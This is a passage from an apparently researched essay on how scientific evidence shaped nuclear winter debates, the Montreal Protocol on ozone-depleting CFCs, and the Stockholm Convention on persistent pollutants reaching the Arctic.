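Research slowed after the Cold War and revived in 2007, when several of the original scientists used modern climate models to study a war between India and Pakistan. They assumed that 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs would put 5 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere. By the formula above, that much soot, spread around the globe, would block only about 5 per cent of sunlight, or somewhat more because pure soot absorbs more than ordinary smoke. But the soot would stay there for years and affect one harvest after another. The models gave an average cooling of a little over 1°C.

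The same researchers also went back to a war between the United States and Russia. According to Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, they found that such a war could still cool the earth as much as the last ice age did, even though the world's stock of nuclear weapons has fallen from about 70,000 in 1986 to roughly 12,000. A 2022 study in *Nature Food* then estimated the effect on food supplies and found that more than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, which by then had larger arsenals, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia. Most of them would starve in countries that had not been bombed.

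Scientists at the American weapons laboratories have disputed the new results. In 2018 a team at Los Alamos calculated that most of the soot from the India–Pakistan war would stay too low to cause lasting global cooling. Ross argues that such disagreements follow institutional interests, since the laboratories benefit from an aggressive nuclear policy and university scientists often favour disarmament. That is plausible as a general pattern, but a 1983 study at Livermore, another weapons laboratory, found severe cooling, so a scientist's employer does not determine the results of the models.

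Congress ordered a new assessment in 2021, and the National Academies published it in June 2025 as *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War*. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs the weapons laboratories, paid for the study. The committee considered four scenarios, from a single explosion to a large exchange. As Ross summarizes the findings, published studies largely agree that a large amount of soot in the upper atmosphere would cool the whole planet, but differ on whether city fires would send that much soot so high. The academy's earlier committee had identified much the same gap in 1984. Computers have improved greatly since then, but nobody has observed a modern city burning after a nuclear attack.

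### Voting on whether to study it

The finding has had more influence on countries without nuclear weapons. In 2017 a United Nations conference adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. Ross lists the prospect of severe climatic disruption among its supporters' important reasons, and they also cited the direct suffering the weapons cause. No nuclear-armed state has joined. Most governments that accepted the 1963 test ban also had no nuclear weapons to give up, but that treaty did include the leading nuclear powers.

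In December 2024 the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on the effects of nuclear war. UNA-UK, a British group that supports the UN, reports that 144 countries voted for it, including China and eight members of NATO, while Britain, France and Russia voted against it. Russia opposed the study even though the Soviet government had publicized nuclear winter in the 1980s, when the finding embarrassed the United States.

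The panel's 21 members must cover subjects from climate and radiation to public health and the world economy, according to the UN disarmament office's page *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*. They first met in September 2025. Isabelle Williams of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, called their budget "extremely tight". Their report, due in 2027, will be the first UN study of the subject since 1988.

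Nuclear-armed states have meanwhile become less willing to acknowledge the harm nuclear war would cause. At the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, they opposed draft language on its catastrophic humanitarian and environmental consequences, according to Pugwash's *Stockholm workshop on Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026). A large majority of other states wanted to keep the language, and the conference ended without an agreed document.

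The Nordic countries would be among the worst affected by a nuclear winter. In some models presented at the workshop, their staple crops fail almost completely for up to five years. Yet Nordic governments have abstained on UN resolutions about the effects of nuclear war, reportedly because they fear that opponents could use such initiatives to challenge NATO's reliance on nuclear deterrence. Since Russia's invasion of Ukraine, they have evidently worried more about losing that protection than about the climate after a war.

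## The ozone hole and the Montreal Protocol, 1974–1990

In 1974 two chemists calculated that gases from spray cans and refrigerators would thin the ozone layer, which screens out harmful ultraviolet light. Instruments could check this forecast, unlike that of nuclear winter. In 1985 British scientists reported an ozone loss over Antarctica, the "ozone hole", that was far worse than anyone had predicted. Governments agreed in 1987 to halve their use of the gases and in 1990 to end it. Scientists discovered the hole before the 1987 treaty and proved its cause just after, so comparing the two agreements helps show what each finding contributed.

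### How chlorine destroys ozone

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms per molecule instead of two. Most ozone is in the stratosphere, 10 to 50 kilometres up, where it absorbs ultraviolet light that would otherwise damage DNA and cause more skin cancers and cataracts. Scientists measure the total ozone overhead in Dobson units. One hundred units is enough ozone to form a layer one millimetre thick at ground-level pressure.

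Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) seemed ideal industrial chemicals because they are cheap, stable, nonflammable and nontoxic. In 1971 the British scientist James Lovelock and his colleagues found that almost all the CFCs ever made were still in the air. *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (Haas 1992) notes that Lovelock assumed they were harmless.

Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, of the University of California, Irvine, worked out where the gases would end up and published their answer in *Nature* in June 1974. Nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down, so they slowly rise until they are above most of the ozone. There, strong ultraviolet light splits them and frees chlorine atoms. Two other American scientists, Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone, had already calculated while studying rocket exhaust that free chlorine would destroy ozone in a chain reaction:

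Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom emerges unchanged and can repeat the cycle, so a single atom can destroy roughly 100,000 ozone molecules. CFCs also remain a source of chlorine for a long time. *The Antarctic ozone hole* (Douglass, Newman and Solomon, 2014) gives average atmospheric lifetimes of 52 years for CFC-11 and 102 years for CFC-12, the two most common types.

### Spray cans and a convention without limits

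The theory got little publicity until Molina and Rowland presented it at a chemistry conference that September. American consumers then turned against CFC spray cans, and sales collapsed between 1976 and 1978, before any federal rule took effect. In 1978 the United States banned CFCs in most sprays, and Canada, Sweden and Norway adopted similar bans. The bans were cheap because other propellants were available, but CFC use in refrigeration, foam and electronics kept growing.

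In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences forecast an eventual ozone loss of about 16 per cent. It lowered the forecast to 5 to 9 per cent over a century in 1982, and to 2 to 4 per cent in 1984. Pressure for further rules faded, and DuPont, the largest CFC maker, suspended its search for substitutes.

International talks began in 1982 and soon stalled. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted a worldwide ban on CFC sprays, while the European Community wanted a cap on production capacity. Each side proposed what it had already done at home. European factories had spare capacity, so their output could have grown for years under the cap.

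On 22 March 1985, about twenty governments signed the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer. This framework convention committed them to research and sharing information but set no limits on CFCs. The conference also asked for negotiations on a protocol, to be completed by 1987 if possible. The discovery of the ozone hole was published eight weeks later, so it explains neither the convention nor the plan to negotiate a protocol.

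### The readings from Halley Bay

Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey published their paper in *Nature* on 16 May 1985. At their station, Halley Bay, at 76 degrees south, they measured ozone with a Dobson spectrophotometer, a ground-based instrument that compares sunlight at two ultraviolet wavelengths. Ozone absorbs one wavelength much more strongly than the other, so the researchers could calculate how much ozone was overhead from the ratio between the two.

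The October average had fallen from about 300 units in the 1960s to about 200 by 1984. Douglass and colleagues describe this as a drop of about 30 per cent. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator on ozone, put it at 40 per cent when he testified to the Senate (Benedick (2005), in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*), perhaps because he was comparing different years. The loss appeared only in the southern spring. Farman's team suspected that CFCs were responsible and that the extreme cold contributed. They were right about both, though not about the detailed chemistry.

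Benedick also repeats a popular story that satellites had missed the hole because their computers rejected such low readings. Bhartia and McPeters (2018), who worked on the data at NASA, correct this story in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole*. NASA's software flagged readings far below 200 units because it could not process them reliably. Processing was running about nine months late, so the readings for October 1983 were not processed until June 1984. The team spotted the problem within hours and compared its figures with ground readings from the South Pole, which were normal and about twice as high. The South Pole readings were wrong, probably because of an operator's mistake. Correct readings arrived that October and confirmed the satellite data, and in December the team submitted a summary for a conference.

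A submission five months before the British paper is hard to reconcile with the popular story, although NASA scientists have an obvious interest in defending their own work. There were other missed chances. In October 1983 Shanklin wrote to a NASA centre asking whether satellites could confirm his low readings, but the centre did not handle the satellite data. A Japanese scientist, Shigeru Chubachi, reported low ozone over Syowa station at a conference in 1984, and hardly anyone noticed.

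In August 1985, NASA's team presented a map in Prague showing that the ozone loss covered all of Antarctica, which measurements from one station could not establish. *The New York Times* printed the map on 7 November.

The British government opposed strong controls on CFCs at the time. In 1985 it stopped paying for the Antarctic ozone research, according to Benedick, and the American chemical manufacturers' association paid instead. The association also opposed controls, but it wanted an answer so that its members could plan.

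### Why the models missed it

Existing models predicted that the world's total ozone would fall by only about 1 per cent a decade, with most of the loss about 40 kilometres up. The chain reaction that Molina and Rowland described requires single oxygen atoms, which are plentiful at that height but scarce in the lower stratosphere. Most of the chlorine lower down is also bound in hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate, which do not attack ozone.

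The Antarctic winter removes both obstacles. A ring of strong winds, the polar vortex, isolates the air over the continent, which cools below −80°C. Thin clouds form even though the stratosphere is extremely dry. On the surface of the cloud particles, the two harmless compounds react with each other:

HCl + ClONO₂ → Cl₂ + HNO₃

When the sun returns in late August, even weak light splits the Cl₂ into chlorine atoms. These destroy ozone in a cycle that does not need single oxygen atoms:

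2 Cl + 2 O₃ → 2 ClO + 2 O₂

ClO + ClO → Cl₂O₂

Cl₂O₂ + light → 2 Cl + O₂

The cycle removes 1 to 2 per cent of the ozone a day. By early October, nearly all the ozone at altitudes between about 16 and 20 kilometres is gone.

Two ClO molecules have to meet for the cycle to continue, so its speed rises with the square of their concentration. Three times as much ClO destroys ozone about nine times as fast, which helps explain why the hole seemed to open so suddenly. Douglass and colleagues show that ozone over Halley Bay fell from the 1970s as chlorine rose. Benedick therefore goes too far when he says that chlorine over Antarctica had tripled from its natural level of 0.6 parts per billion with no effect on ozone until it passed a threshold of about 2 parts per billion. But the damage became obvious only when the air already contained too much chlorine, and much of it would stay there for decades.

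### From Geneva to Montreal

On 3 November 1986 the United States set out its principles for a protocol, and talks began in Geneva in December. The United States wanted a freeze on CFCs followed by cuts that might reach 95 per cent, while the European Community wanted little more than a freeze. On 16 September 1987, in Montreal, 24 states and the Community signed a compromise. Its parties would freeze their use of five CFCs at the 1986 level from 1989, then cut it to 20 per cent below that level from 1993 and 50 per cent below from 1998. They would also freeze their use of three halons, related chemicals that contain bromine and are used mainly in fire extinguishers.

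| Date | Science | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| June 1974 | Molina and Rowland's theory | |
| 1978 | | US ban on most CFC sprays |
| 22 March 1985 | | Vienna Convention, without limits |
| 16 May 1985 | Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin's paper on the hole | |
| December 1986 | | Start of talks on a protocol |
| 16 September 1987 | | Montreal Protocol, with a 50% cut |
| About two weeks later | First results from research aircraft over Antarctica | |
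| 14 March 1988 | | US Senate's approval of the protocol |
| 15 March 1988 | Ozone Trends Panel's report | |
| 24 March 1988 | | DuPont's decision to stop making CFCs |
| 29 June 1990 | | London agreement on a full phase-out |

Benedick argues that the treaty rested on "scientific theories rather than on proven facts". Thirty years of measurements had shown no significant ozone loss over the middle latitudes, where most people in the negotiating countries lived. The few available readings of ultraviolet light at ground level had actually fallen. Most scientists regarded the hole as an anomaly, because it did not fit the models and might have had a natural cause. Some thought that changing winds were simply moving ozone-poor air over Antarctica. The models that scientists compared for the negotiators in April 1987 did not include the hole, because nobody yet knew how to calculate it.

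The opposing view is that the hole made the talks urgent even though the negotiators left it out of their calculations. The political scientist Karen Litfin argued that the hole made precaution respectable. A hole that newspapers could map was easier to picture than a 3 per cent loss of ozone in the next century. Douglass and colleagues call it a "vivid backdrop" to the talks. In March 1985 governments could not agree on a spray-can ban. Thirty months later they accepted a 50 per cent cut in all the main uses, even though the academy's latest forecast was its mildest yet. In May 1987, before anyone had shown what caused the hole, West Germany was already seeking to eliminate CFCs by 2000.

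Benedick and his critics can both be right, since he is describing the negotiators' formal case and they are describing the pressure on the negotiators. Bhartia and McPeters, who would have good reason to stress the hole's importance, write that it "arguably" did not directly influence the signing. The hole probably helped turn a freeze into a 50 per cent cut, but how much it helped is hard to say because the economics of CFCs changed in the same thirty months.

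### Cancers, costs and DuPont

In 1987 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that if CFC use continued to grow, there would be more than 150 million extra cases of skin cancer and more than 3 million deaths among Americans then alive or born by 2075. As in the estimates for fallout, the agency multiplied a small added risk by a large population. But there was less dispute about whether the risk was real, because doctors already knew that light-skinned people get more skin cancer in sunnier places.

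The agency's final analysis, in 1988, compared the costs and benefits to the United States in 1985 dollars:

| | Cost | Benefit |
|---|---|---|
| All parties carry out the protocol | $21 billion | $3,575 billion |
| The United States makes the same cuts alone | $21 billion | $1,363 billion |

Nearly all the benefit came from preventing cancer deaths. The estimate of that benefit depends on guesses about a century of CFC use and the money value of a life, but the treaty would still have been worth its cost even if the estimate was 170 times too high. The United States would have gained even if nobody else complied, because its own cuts protected its people. Other countries' cuts were worth a further $2,200 billion to the United States, which gave it a strong reason to press for a treaty.

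The final figures came out after the signing, but the White House's Council of Economic Advisers had reached a similar conclusion in 1987. That spring, some officials in the Reagan administration were trying to weaken the American position and replace Benedick as chief negotiator. The press reported that the interior secretary had recommended hats and sunglasses instead of controls. The economists' finding, which depended on the models rather than on the ozone hole, helped Benedick's side win the argument.

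American companies had changed their position earlier. In September 1986 an alliance of firms that made and used CFCs, which had long fought regulation, said it would accept international limits on growth in CFCs, and DuPont said the same within days. DuPont cited new model results showing that continued growth in CFC use would eventually deplete ozone, but it also had commercial reasons that made limits much easier to accept. Although it made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, they brought in only about 2 per cent of its revenue. It thought substitutes, which would cost more, could be ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. It also feared that Congress or the EPA would restrict American producers alone and leave the market to Europeans, whereas an international agreement would bind its competitors too.

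The European Community was the main opponent of cuts. Its position relied heavily on information from a few large chemical companies, and Benedick recalls seeing an official Community instruction on the letterhead of the French producer Atochem. The threat of trade restrictions put pressure on these firms. In February 1987 two US senators introduced bills requiring the United States to cut CFCs on its own and restrict imports from countries that did not. When one of the senators asked Benedick about the bills at a hearing in May, he said they had helped him in the negotiations.

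### Proof of the cause

While diplomats were finishing the treaty in Montreal, research aircraft were flying from southern Chile into the Antarctic vortex. In August, instruments on one of them, a converted U-2 spy plane, had found high levels of chlorine monoxide (ClO) inside the vortex but ozone still close to normal. On 16 September, the day of the signing, they found high ClO again, but now ozone fell sharply wherever ClO rose. The chlorine theory requires this order, with high ClO first and ozone loss after. Winds alone would not have produced so much ClO or such a close match between ClO and ozone loss.

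NASA and its partners announced the first results about two weeks after the signing, too late to affect the text. On 15 March 1988, the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group that had re-examined all the main ozone records, presented the full assessment. The panel blamed CFCs and halons for the Antarctic hole. It also found that ozone over the northern middle latitudes, including North America, Europe, China and Japan, had fallen by roughly 2 to 3 per cent since 1969. The models had predicted no such loss for at least another twenty years.

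DuPont's response is the clearest evidence in this history that a finding changed a decision. On 4 March its chairman, Richard Heckert, had told three senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. On 24 March, nine days after the panel's report, the company announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether. DuPont had a commercial interest in selling substitutes, but it already had that interest on 4 March, and little else relevant to the decision seems to have changed in those twenty days. One of DuPont's own scientists, Mack McFarland, had worked with the panel, so managers had someone they trusted to explain its report.

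The US Senate approved the Montreal Protocol unanimously on 14 March, the day before the panel reported. The report therefore cannot explain why the United States ratified the protocol, but it can explain the decision to go further.

### Why half was not enough

A 50 per cent cut had looked reasonable when the models predicted a slow, slight loss. It could not close the hole. The yearly change in the amount of a CFC in the air is

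change = emissions − (amount in the air ÷ lifetime)

In the mid-1980s the air contained about 8 million tonnes of CFC-12. The gas has an atmospheric lifetime of about 100 years, so roughly 80,000 tonnes broke down each year, while people released about 400,000 tonnes.

| Emissions of CFC-12 | Released (tonnes a year) | Broken down (tonnes a year) | Change in the air (tonnes a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
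| Mid-1980s level | 400,000 | 80,000 | +320,000 |
| Cut by half | 200,000 | 80,000 | +120,000 |
| Cut by 80% | 80,000 | 80,000 | 0 |
| None | 0 | 80,000 | −80,000 |

Even the 80 per cent cut would only hold the amount of chlorine in the atmosphere steady. According to Benedick, scientists now concluded that chlorine had to fall from 3 parts per billion to about 2 before the Antarctic ozone could recover. If CFC-12 were the only source, this fall would take about 40 years after the last emission. Once governments accepted that CFCs had caused the hole and that it ought to close, they had to change the treaty's terms to aim for a full phase-out.

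The head of the EPA called for a total ban in September 1988. Margaret Thatcher's government, which had held back the rest of the European Community, also changed its position that year after British scientists reported on the new evidence. In March 1989 the Community's twelve members agreed to give up CFCs by the end of the century. On 29 June 1990, in London, the parties to the protocol agreed to phase out CFCs, most halon uses and carbon tetrachloride by 2000.

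Proof of the cause was only one of the things that made this possible. The Trends Panel had also found ozone losses over the richest countries, which made their governments feel more vulnerable, much as reports of dying forests had done in West Germany. Nobody can separate the effect of that finding from that of the proof, because both came in the same report. Compliance was also becoming cheaper. The telephone company AT&T, for example, worked with a Florida citrus grower on new solvents for cleaning circuit boards. Falling costs help explain why governments could choose a phase-out date as early as 2000, but not why they were no longer satisfied with a 50 per cent cut.

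### Bringing in poorer states

Early in the talks an Indian diplomat told Benedick, "Rich man's problem – rich man's solution." Developing countries used few CFCs, but China and India planned to make hundreds of millions of refrigerators. Using CFCs in them could eventually have cancelled out much of the rich countries' cuts.

The protocol gave developing countries ten more years to comply. It also required parties to stop importing CFCs from countries outside the treaty, and later to stop importing products containing them. As more countries joined, those that stayed out had fewer places to buy and sell these goods. This made joining more attractive and discouraged producers from moving to countries without limits.

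China and India still would not join without financial help. In London the parties created a fund to pay developing countries' extra costs, with $160 million for the first three years and $80 million more if both countries joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. By then both had the same evidence as everyone else, and the offer of money changed their position. Every country eventually ratified the protocol. In November 2026 its parties agreed on $695 million for the fund for 2027 to 2029, including $335 million unspent from earlier years, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty.

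### The ozone layer since the phase-out

The protocol requires scientists to reassess the ozone layer at least every four years, and governments have tightened the treaty repeatedly in response. It now covers more than 90 chemicals, up from eight in 1987. *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022), the last full assessment from the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), projects that ozone will return to its 1980 level around 2040 for most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. The full text of the 2026 edition is due at the end of the year.

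The size of each year's hole depends heavily on the weather. The 2025 hole was among the five weakest since 1992 (WMO, 2026). The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring because an unusually strong vortex kept the air cold. It reached 27.1 million square kilometres on 18 September. NOAA (2026), the US agency for oceans and atmosphere, quotes a NASA scientist's estimate that it could have been up to 3.5 million square kilometres larger with as much chlorine and bromine in the air as in 2000. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that levels of these chemicals over the Antarctic have since fallen about a third of the way back to where they were before the hole appeared.

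Measurements of the air have also exposed cheating. Scientists can calculate how much CFC-11 people are still releasing from how much is in the air, how long it lasts and how fast it is declining. In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and his colleagues reported that the decline had slowed by about half since 2012. They calculated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or roughly a quarter, although countries had reported almost no production since 2010. Researchers used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China, where environmental campaigners had found factories using CFC-11 to make insulating foam.

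Emissions then fell substantially. The 2022 assessment says observations had identified the source region for at least half of the unexpected emissions, but the monitoring network has too many gaps to show whether all of them have stopped. The episode is strong evidence that outsiders can detect a large breach without sending inspectors into factories, although it took them about six years. At their November 2026 meeting, the parties discussed adding monitoring stations in poorly covered regions but could not agree on how host countries would run them.

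The Montreal Protocol exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as raw materials for other products, because governments assumed that only about 0.5 per cent would escape. Reimann and colleagues (2026) project that 3.6 per cent will escape, which could delay the recovery of ozone over the middle latitudes by 6 to 11 years, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Not restricted under the Montreal Protocol, feedstock emissions are delaying the recovery*.

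## Arctic contamination and the Stockholm Convention, 1987–2001

Long-lived chemicals such as the insecticides DDT and toxaphene and the industrial oils called PCBs stay near the ground and drift north, unlike CFCs, which do their damage high in the stratosphere. In 1989 researchers reported that the breast milk of Inuit women in northern Quebec contained almost five times as much PCB as that of women in the south of the province. In 2001 governments agreed in Stockholm to eliminate or restrict twelve such chemicals. By then, researchers had shown that Inuit were carrying a great deal of them, but not that the chemicals were making Inuit ill.

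### How the chemicals reach the Arctic

Chemists call these substances persistent organic pollutants. They break down very slowly, dissolve in fat, and evaporate a little in warm weather. Wind carries the vapour until it meets colder air and condenses onto dust, snow or water. The pollutant may evaporate again the next summer, so a molecule can reach the Arctic in several stages over many years. The cold there makes it less likely to evaporate again.

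This "cold condensation" explains only part of the contamination. *Persistent Organic Pollutants*, a chapter from the Arctic Monitoring and Assessment Programme (AMAP), gives as its best example alpha-HCH, an ingredient of a common insecticide. The amount in seawater rises steadily from the Java Sea to the Chukchi Sea, north of the Bering Strait. PCBs and DDT evaporate less easily, and the Bering and Chukchi Seas contained less of them than temperate seas did. PCBs reached Arctic water through long-distance transport, and the food chain then concentrated them to the high levels found in people.

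An animal burns most of the fat it eats but cannot break down most of the PCBs dissolved in that fat, so they stay in its body. AMAP measured about 10 picograms (trillionths of a gram) of PCBs per litre in the Bering and Chukchi Seas. Suppose that PCBs are a million times more concentrated in plankton fat than in the water, and that each further step up the food chain multiplies the concentration by five. These factors are illustrative, but AMAP reports several-fold increases at each step.

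| Where the PCBs are | Nanograms of PCBs per gram |
|---|---|
| Seawater | 0.00001 |
| Fat of plankton | 10 |
| Fat of fish | 50 |
| Fat of seals | 250 |
| Fat of a woman who eats seal | 1,250 |

A woman who eats 50 grams of seal fat a day eats 75 kilograms in about four years. If she burns the fat, excretes none of the PCBs and has 15 kilograms of body fat, all the PCBs from those 75 kilograms collect in her body fat, at five times their concentration in the seal fat. She would have to drink 1.25 million litres of seawater a day to get the same dose.

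Her baby gets a larger dose for its size than she does. If it drinks 700 grams of milk a day that is 4 per cent fat, it takes in 35,000 nanograms of PCBs. For a five-kilogram baby that is 7,000 nanograms per kilogram of body weight, compared with about 210 for a 60-kilogram mother.

### What the milk showed

*High Levels of PCBs in Breast Milk of Inuit Women* (Dewailly, Nantel and colleagues, 1989) compared nursing Inuit mothers from northern Quebec with white women from the south of the province, and found that PCB levels in the Inuit mothers' milk were almost five times as high. A follow-up, *Breast milk contamination by PCDDs, PCDFs and PCBs in Arctic Québec*, analysed 109 samples that Inuit women gave in 1989 and 1990. Levels of PCBs, and of dioxins and furans, which are toxic by-products, were 2 to 10 times those in the south. Researchers also found worrying levels of PCBs in breast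 milk from Broughton Island, in Canada's Northwest Territories.

The PCBs in Inuit mothers' milk probably came from food. Dewailly, Ayotte and colleagues (1993), in *Inuit Exposure to Organochlorines Through the Aquatic Food Chain in Arctic Québec*, measured individual types of PCB in the mothers' milk fat and in the fat of local animals. They concluded that the mothers had the highest known body burden from exposure through food.

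Canada began its Northern Contaminants Program in 1991, and Indigenous organisations took part in it. The same year, the eight Arctic countries set up the Arctic Monitoring and Assessment Programme (AMAP), which drew on more than 400 scientists and administrators. AMAP's first assessment, *Arctic Pollution Issues*, went to ministers in Alta, Norway, in June 1997. It reported that some Indigenous groups were taking in more of the chemicals than health authorities considered tolerable.

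AMAP also examined where the contaminants came from. Some sources were in the Arctic itself. The 63 radar stations that the United States and Canada had built across the far north to detect Soviet bombers and missiles, for example, had used an estimated 30 tonnes of PCBs. But AMAP concluded that across much of the region only transport from further south could account for the contaminant levels. Toxaphene was the clearest case. American cotton farmers had used it widely until the early 1980s, and it was the main contaminant in Canadian Arctic fish despite having no known source in the Arctic.

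PCBs and DDT had clearly damaged seals in the Baltic and birds of prey in several countries, but the evidence of harm to people in the Arctic was much weaker. AMAP described the effects on them as "suspected but not yet fully understood". It recommended that mothers keep breastfeeding and that people keep eating traditional food, because the benefits of both were well known.

Stronger studies of Inuit children came after the treaty. *Effect of Prenatal Exposure to Polychlorinated Biphenyls* (Dallaire, Dewailly and colleagues, 2006) examined the medical records of 343 Inuit children and found more ear and chest infections among those with higher PCB exposure before birth. A later review, *Exploring the relationships between nutrition and brain health among Indigenous Peoples*, reports links between PCBs and poorer memory, but mixed results on how children process information.

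### A regional protocol, then a global treaty

Canada first worked through the 1979 convention on air pollution, which had dealt with acid rain. The convention's members signed a protocol on persistent organic pollutants in Aarhus, Denmark, in June 1998. The protocol covered Europe, North America and parts of the former Soviet Union, which was not enough to protect the Arctic. India was not a member, and by AMAP's figures it accounted for about 97 per cent of the alpha-HCH used worldwide in 1990.

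The UN Environment Programme's governing council called for global action in 1995 and launched treaty negotiations in February 1997, according to *Summary report, 29 September* (2025) from the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which covers UN environmental talks. AMAP's assessment reached ministers four months later, so it cannot explain the decision to negotiate, although the breast-milk studies came early enough to have contributed. The assessment could still strengthen the Arctic governments' case once the talks had begun. It recommended that they support a binding agreement on twelve named chemicals, which became the treaty's first list.

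### Inuit in the negotiations

The Arctic studies identified a particular people who bore the risk, whereas nobody could name the people whom fallout would kill. Representatives of the Inuit could therefore speak to governments directly. Aqqaluk Lynge, president of the Inuit Circumpolar Conference, which represents Inuit across the Arctic, responded to AMAP's full assessment in 1998. Down To Earth's *Poisoned land* reported him saying that many Inuit women now thought twice about breastfeeding, which he called "a wake-up call to the world". In 1999 his organisation gave the UN Environment Programme a soapstone carving of an Inuit mother and child. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Inuit mother and child soapstone statue* (2025) shows it still on the platform at the convention's meeting in April 2025.

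In *The canary in the coal mine*, a 2006 thesis on the negotiations, Lasalle argues that Inuit and other Arctic Indigenous peoples presented the findings as bodily harm to innocent people. These peoples had gained little from the chemicals and could not easily avoid them. Utah families could have switched to powdered milk to avoid fallout, but Inuit would have had to give up foods central to their health and culture. Even then, mothers would have passed the PCBs already in their bodies to their children.

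According to Lasalle, this argument convinced Canada, which then used the Inuit's situation to persuade other states. A Canadian official, John Buccini, chaired the negotiations. Sheila Watt-Cloutier, who led the Inuit Circumpolar Council's Canadian branch, said in the council's *Inuit applaud Canada's leadership and the global effort to eliminate toxic substances* that Canada's negotiators had "listened to and acted upon the concerns of northern aboriginal peoples". She was thanking an ally, so her praise is weaker evidence than the treaty's preamble, which names Arctic Indigenous communities as particularly at risk. However, the preamble is not legally binding, and Lasalle does not claim to explain why the treaty exists.

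Watt-Cloutier also pressed governments to act before the treaty took effect, because Indigenous peoples "need the taps turned off". AMAP's chapter cites a model in which, after a complete worldwide ban on DDT, the amount in soil would fall by 30 per cent each decade, the amount in the air by 10 per cent and the amount in the oceans by only 1 or 2 per cent. After thirty years, about a third of the DDT in soil and nearly all of it in the oceans would remain.

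### Why these twelve

Governments adopted the Stockholm Convention on 22 May 2001, and it took effect in 2004. It initially covered eight pesticides (aldrin, chlordane, DDT, dieldrin, endrin, heptachlor, mirex and toxaphene), along with hexachlorobenzene, PCBs, dioxins and furans. Parties must eliminate some of these chemicals, restrict others, and reduce unintentional releases from factories and incinerators.

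The main rival explanation for the treaty is that eliminating the chemicals cost little. Rich countries had already banned most of the twelve, largely because of damage to wildlife closer to home. AMAP found that production of aldrin, dieldrin and endrin had stopped, and that mirex production seemed to have stopped too. A government that had already paid for its own ban lost almost nothing by asking other countries to adopt one.

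Chemicals that rich countries still used had to wait, even where AMAP had found them in the Arctic.

| Chemical | Use in 1997, according to AMAP | Year governments listed it |
|---|---|---|
| Toxaphene | Banned in the United States; similar products in Mexico and Central America | 2001 |
| Lindane (a form of HCH) | North America, Europe, Japan and India | 2009 |
| Endosulfan | Arctic countries and elsewhere | 2011 |
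| Chlorpyrifos | Arctic countries and elsewhere | 2025 |

Hexachlorocyclohexane (HCH) was the most abundant persistent organic pollutant in Arctic air, yet no form of it was on the Stockholm Convention's first list. The omission had some scientific basis, since HCH dissolves more readily in water than PCBs do and so builds up less in fat. But if Arctic exposure had decided the list, negotiators would at least have had to explain leaving HCH out.

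The convention also allowed exemptions where an immediate ban could have been harmful or expensive. Countries with malaria could keep spraying DDT against mosquitoes, because a ban might have led to more deaths from the disease. Countries had until 2025 to stop using PCBs in old electrical equipment.

Without the Arctic findings, governments would probably still have agreed to control most of these chemicals, because doing so cost rich states little. But the treaty might have come later, and Canada would have had less reason to lead. The findings also exposed a problem with national bans, since people in a country that had stopped using a chemical could still be eating it decades later.

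### How new evidence adds a chemical

Any party can nominate a chemical for the list. A committee of government-appointed experts, the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee, then checks it for four properties:

- It persists, normally with a half-life of more than two months in water or six months in soil or sediment.
- It accumulates, for example by reaching more than 5,000 times the water's concentration in aquatic animals.
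- It travels far. For a chemical that moves through the air, the usual test is a half-life there of more than two days.
- There is evidence that it can harm people or wildlife.

If the chemical passes, the committee writes a risk profile and decides whether the likely harm far from the source justifies global action. Under the convention, a lack of full scientific certainty must not stop a proposal at this stage. The committee then considers costs and substitutes and makes a recommendation to the parties, who make the final decision.

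The parties added nine chemicals in 2009, and the list has since grown to more than thirty. In 2025 they added chlorpyrifos and two groups of industrial chemicals, medium-chain chlorinated paraffins and long-chain perfluorocarboxylic acids. Under the United Nations' *Amendments to Annex A* (2025), the new listings take effect on 16 December 2026, except for parties that opt out. Chlorpyrifos, which Indian pesticide makers had fought to keep off the list, has exemptions for use against pests on 18 crops, including barley and wheat. Some uses of the chlorinated paraffins may continue until 2041.

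Some of the bargaining takes place after the scientists have finished. A critic quoted in Down To Earth's *New proposal to add exemptions for a banned hazardous chemical* complained that governments had added exemptions the committee never discussed. In 2025 the parties also reopened the earlier listing of UV-328, a plastic additive, to let aircraft makers use it in sealants and adhesives.

The committee can disagree about how much evidence is enough. In October 2025 it found that brominated dioxins, which form when people burn plastics and electronic waste, met all the criteria. But the BRS Secretariat's *Experts defer decision on new dioxins* (2025) reports that members could not agree that global controls were warranted and put off the decision. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, they asked one another how many studies a risk profile must cite to count as conclusive. A revised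 profile was on the agenda when the committee met in Rome in September 2026.

### The American signature

The convention has 186 parties. The United States signed it in 2001 but has never ratified it. It had already banned most of the twelve chemicals on the first list, so that list would have required little change. The main dispute in Congress was over how American law should treat chemicals that the parties added later. A state can avoid part of this problem by declaring, when it joins, that no new listing will bind it until it ratifies that listing separately. The United States could therefore have accepted the evidence on the original twelve and still decided each later case separately.

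## Industry campaigns against the evidence, from CFCs to climate

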